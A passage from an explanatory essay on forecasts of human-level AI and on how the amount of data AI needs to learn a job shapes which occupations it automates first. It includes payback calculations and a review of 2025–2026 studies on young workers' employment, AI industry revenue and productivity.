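Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which is a lower standard. People typically can learn a new job, so Minimal AGI still needs some ability to learn quickly. But his date leaves only 13 months, which is very little time to invent a new learning algorithm, test it and train a leading model with it. His forecast is most plausible if current methods, or ones that laboratories are already testing, are nearly good enough.

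Hassabis and Legg work at the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters. They know about unpublished research, but they also have reasons to be optimistic about their own work. Other specialists have been more cautious about very early dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

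Patel's forecast depends more explicitly on better learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Timelines June 2025* (2025), he rejected the view that, even if all AI progress stopped, the AI of the time would transform the economy far more than the internet did. He thought large companies were slow to use it because it was hard to get ordinary human work out of a model that doesn't keep learning. The models that improved at Earthborne Rangers in late 2026 are some early evidence that this is changing.

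These dates are for different events. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive by 2028 without contradicting Erdil, who is forecasting when AI will do all remote work. Transformative AI could come later than either, since physical work is a large part of the economy.

### What each position predicts

The four positions make different predictions about what has to happen before transformative AI arrives, so different observations should change their dates:

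| Position | Prediction | What would change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force experience is enough | The date depends on compute and the supply of practice tasks. It could be around 2030 if recent growth continues, or more than a decade later if spending levels off. | Later, if ten times more practice improves mathematics and programming but barely improves work without a reliable score. |
| A better way of learning is needed | Extra chips don't help much until someone finds the method. Transformative AI could follow soon afterwards. | Earlier, if a new method lets a system keep improving at an unfamiliar job for months. If a model did this with existing methods, the position itself would be in doubt. |
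| Scale and prior learning can close the gap | Larger models learn new tasks from less and less experience, so the date follows growth in compute. | Later, if small and large models trained in the same way need equally many attempts to learn a new task. |
| Compute first automates AI research | AI research speeds up sharply while most other jobs have changed little. A more efficient learning method then spreads AI to those jobs. | Earlier, if AI agents invent a learning method that beats the best human one. Later, if progress slows along with compute despite a huge increase in AI researchers. |

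## What follows for jobs and wages

A system that learns inefficiently can still replace people, because a developer pays to train it once and every copy can use the result. A law firm has to train each graduate it hires, but it can run ten copies of an AI lawyer without training any of them. Poor sample efficiency therefore adds a fixed cost to automating each occupation. That cost is trivial where many people do the same work but may be prohibitive where few do, so the amount of data AI needs to learn a job affects which jobs it reaches first.

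### How long training takes to pay for itself

Let *C* be the cost of automating an occupation, *N* the number of workers the AI replaces, *w* their yearly wage, and *r* the yearly cost of running the AI in place of one worker. The time it takes to recover the cost, in years, is

*C* / (*N* × (*w* − *r*)).

Suppose automating an occupation costs $200 million, each worker earns $80,000 a year, and running the AI costs a quarter of that wage. Replacing a worker then saves $60,000 a year. If the occupation has 100,000 workers, the savings are $6 billion a year and cover the cost of automating it in about 12 days. If it has 500 workers, the savings are $30 million a year and take nearly 7 years to cover the cost.

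The $200 million figure is only an illustration. If each kind of task needs 1,000 practice tasks at $1,000 apiece, $200 million would pay for 200 kinds of task, which might be enough to cover a varied office job.

Jobs also change, and if the developer has to redo a fifth of the training every year to keep up, that costs $40 million a year. Automating the occupation with 500 workers saves only $30 million a year, so the developer never recovers its money. With 100,000 workers, it still does so in about 12 days. At this rate of change, automation loses money in any occupation with fewer than about 670 workers.

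The cost of running the AI matters at least as much as the number of workers, because automation saves no money if the AI costs as much to run as a person earns. Erdil expects this to be a serious limit. In 2025 he estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online.

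Wages would probably fall too. People competing with an AI that costs $20,000 a year to run might accept $40,000 instead of $80,000, which would cut the saving per worker to a third. The payback time would rise to 37 days in the large occupation and 20 years in the small one. Lower pay could therefore save jobs in the small occupation, but in the large one it would have to fall almost to the AI's running cost before automation stopped being worthwhile for employers.

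### Large occupations before small ones

If brute-force experience is how AI learns to work, it should reach large, standardised occupations first. Small, varied or fast-changing ones should hold out longer, even if each of their tasks is no harder. The table compares the $200 million system with one that needs a hundredth of the data, assuming that its training cost falls in proportion:

| Workers in the occupation | Payback at $200 million | Payback at $2 million |
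|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 1 day |
| 500 | nearly 7 years | 24 days |
| 50 | 67 years | 8 months |

Better sample efficiency makes almost no difference to the largest occupation, where automation already pays. It makes a very large difference to the smallest.

How soon AI could take over a task depends on how many people do it, whatever their job titles. Perhaps only a few hundred people arrange the transport of museum exhibits, but part of their work is writing emails and filling in customs forms, which millions of others also do. AI could take over that part early and leave a person to decide how to handle a fragile statue. Conversely, a large occupation such as teaching may be less standardised than its size suggests.

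An AI that learned on the job would reach large and small occupations at about the same time. Nobody would need to build thousands of practice tasks for it, because it could learn from roughly as much experience as a new employee gets. Forethought thinks it could also learn from data as messy as what people learn from, which would remove much of the cost of preparing the data.

Such a system might learn faster than people, because its copies could share what they learned. Patel thinks pooling the experience of copies throughout the economy could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" without further progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo has described a more gradual route, in which developers retrain a model on workplace data every week and eventually every day. The model would still do better at common jobs at first, since they would supply the most data.

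### Forecasts for office work

In 2025, Patel argued that a model that doesn't keep learning makes a poor worker. He compared instructing one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

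In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies that Patel could save those rewritten paragraphs and show them to the model next time. He adds that employers invest heavily in people, many of whom cost more than they bring in for years, while few firms have put comparable effort into training an AI for one role. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that problems such as confusion or difficulty acting independently held AI back on most useful tasks, rather than a failure to learn on the job.

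The gains on EBR-bench in late 2026 suggest that notes can preserve more learning than the saxophone comparison implies, at least over about a week's worth of play. It is still unknown whether they can preserve what an employee learns in a year.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email. He gave the same odds that by 2032 one could pick up the details and preferences of a job as well as a person does. If he is right, for about four years AI will be able to do a lot of common office work but not learn an unusual job, and people in small occupations will be much safer than people in large ones. Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, which would leave almost no gap.

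The LessWrong essay that attributes most of the data gap to unfair comparisons argues that automation could be rapid even if AI always needed 100 times as much data as people, because each additional copy of a trained model needs only the computing power to run it. People would keep an advantage only in work that costs more to automate than their wages, and in work that changes faster than a developer can retrain a model or the model can adapt from its input.

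The break-even calculation supports this claim for large occupations. Even if automating the occupation with 100,000 workers cost $20 billion, the developer would recover the money in a little over three years. But the calculation does not estimate how much work consists of tasks a developer can prepare for, and Patel is more cautious about this.

Patel would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work. This could happen even if AI writes most of the code. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce twice as much software, and the price of software halves. If customers then buy three times as much, firms need 50% more engineers. If customers buy only 1.5 times as much, firms need 25% fewer. The result depends on how much useful software people couldn't previously afford, and on whether some of the work still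 requires engineers.

Organisations may also be slow to adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society transforms more than progress in AI's capabilities will. The 12-day payback applies only if employers replace all 100,000 people at once. If they replaced 5,000 a year, the last would leave after 20 years, but the developer would still recover its $200 million in about 14 months. Slow adoption would therefore delay job losses much more than it would discourage developers from automating the work.

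Patel rejected the idea that old-fashioned management kept large companies from using AI. If he is right, adoption could jump once models learn on the job, but if Kapoor and colleagues are right, firms will still need years to reorganise their work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They followed the same firms throughout, using records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with.

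The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group, it grew by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in those two groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

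Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly responded, so the early effect, whatever its cause, has been on who gets a job rather than on pay. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and average pay can hold steady if firms hire fewer beginners.

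Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its model Claude, which separate those where Claude does a task from those where it helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude mainly did the task. Employment was flat or rising where it mainly helped, especially for experienced workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers report that young people lost ground in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice.

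This is roughly what one would expect from AI that has learned from a vast amount of text but learns little on the job. It can more easily replace beginners with textbook knowledge than experienced workers who know the customers. Firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced people, unless AI can do the experienced workers' jobs by then.

### How much of the gap AI explains

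Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have hurt young office workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. In firms the researchers could follow from 2018, young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9.1 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

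This result has two plausible explanations. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, in which case the original figure overstates AI's effect. Or AI may mainly affect graduates' work, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between them.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hit beginners hardest, because people who already have jobs don't need to be hired. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against this being the whole explanation. They don't claim to have measured AI's effect, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

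Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the main American survey of employment. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because it is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no spike in 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree.

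Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

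French data shows a similar pattern to the American payrolls. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Finding the pattern in a second country makes a purely American explanation less likely, although both were also recovering from the pandemic.

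SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. Only about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it. People don't always know why they lost a job, and the question about job loss doesn't cover jobs that employers never advertised. If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, a survey like this will miss most of the effect.

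The evidence on Patel's bet is mixed. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose by 15% while employment of young developers fell by 20%. Senior and AI-related roles led the recovery in listings. Total demand for engineers could therefore rise, as Patel expects, while beginners find it harder to get jobs. But listings are a weak measure of demand, because AI makes them easier to write and employers may post some with little intention of hiring.

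None of these studies tests whether AI reaches large occupations first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by exposure to AI, not size. A researcher could use the same payroll records to compare large and small occupations that are equally exposed. If brute-force training is driving the change, hiring should fall first in the large ones. If size makes no difference, either AI is already learning small jobs cheaply or something else is reducing hiring.

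### Revenue and productivity

AI companies' revenue gives some idea of how much work their customers are paying for. Erdil compares it with the $20 trillion a year that people earn in jobs they could do remotely. In April 2025 he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars, or one to a few thousandths of those earnings.

A yardstick of $20 trillion in revenue may be too demanding. If AI costs a quarter as much as the worker it replaces, it could do all $20 trillion worth of work for $5 trillion. With revenue doubling every year, the industry would reach $5 trillion two years before $20 trillion.

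Erdil also calculated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, roughly the world's average output per person. Revenue per unit of computing power hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become far more capable. Total revenue had grown because companies were running more chips, which suggests AI was not yet replacing highly paid workers on a large scale.

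Those figures predate the models of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This fits both the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organisations are slow to change and Patel's view that AI isn't yet a good enough worker.

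Revenue from AI doesn't measure how many people it has replaced, because a subscription that helps a programmer work faster counts the same as one that does a programmer's job.

If AI were replacing many workers without reducing output, output per hour of work should rise. Carollo and colleagues think that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman similarly believes AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

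The pattern expected from brute force would be slow to appear in national figures. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so completely automating an occupation of 100,000 people would affect about one worker in 1,600.

The AI boom has also created jobs for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6% and lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

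That is roughly half a million people, enough to hide the loss of five occupations with 100,000 workers each. The estimate comes from a single model, as Furman stresses, and leaves out any gains in productivity. In that model, if the building stopped and the gains in share prices disappeared, unemployment would rise by about as much as it had fallen, even if AI hadn't replaced anyone.
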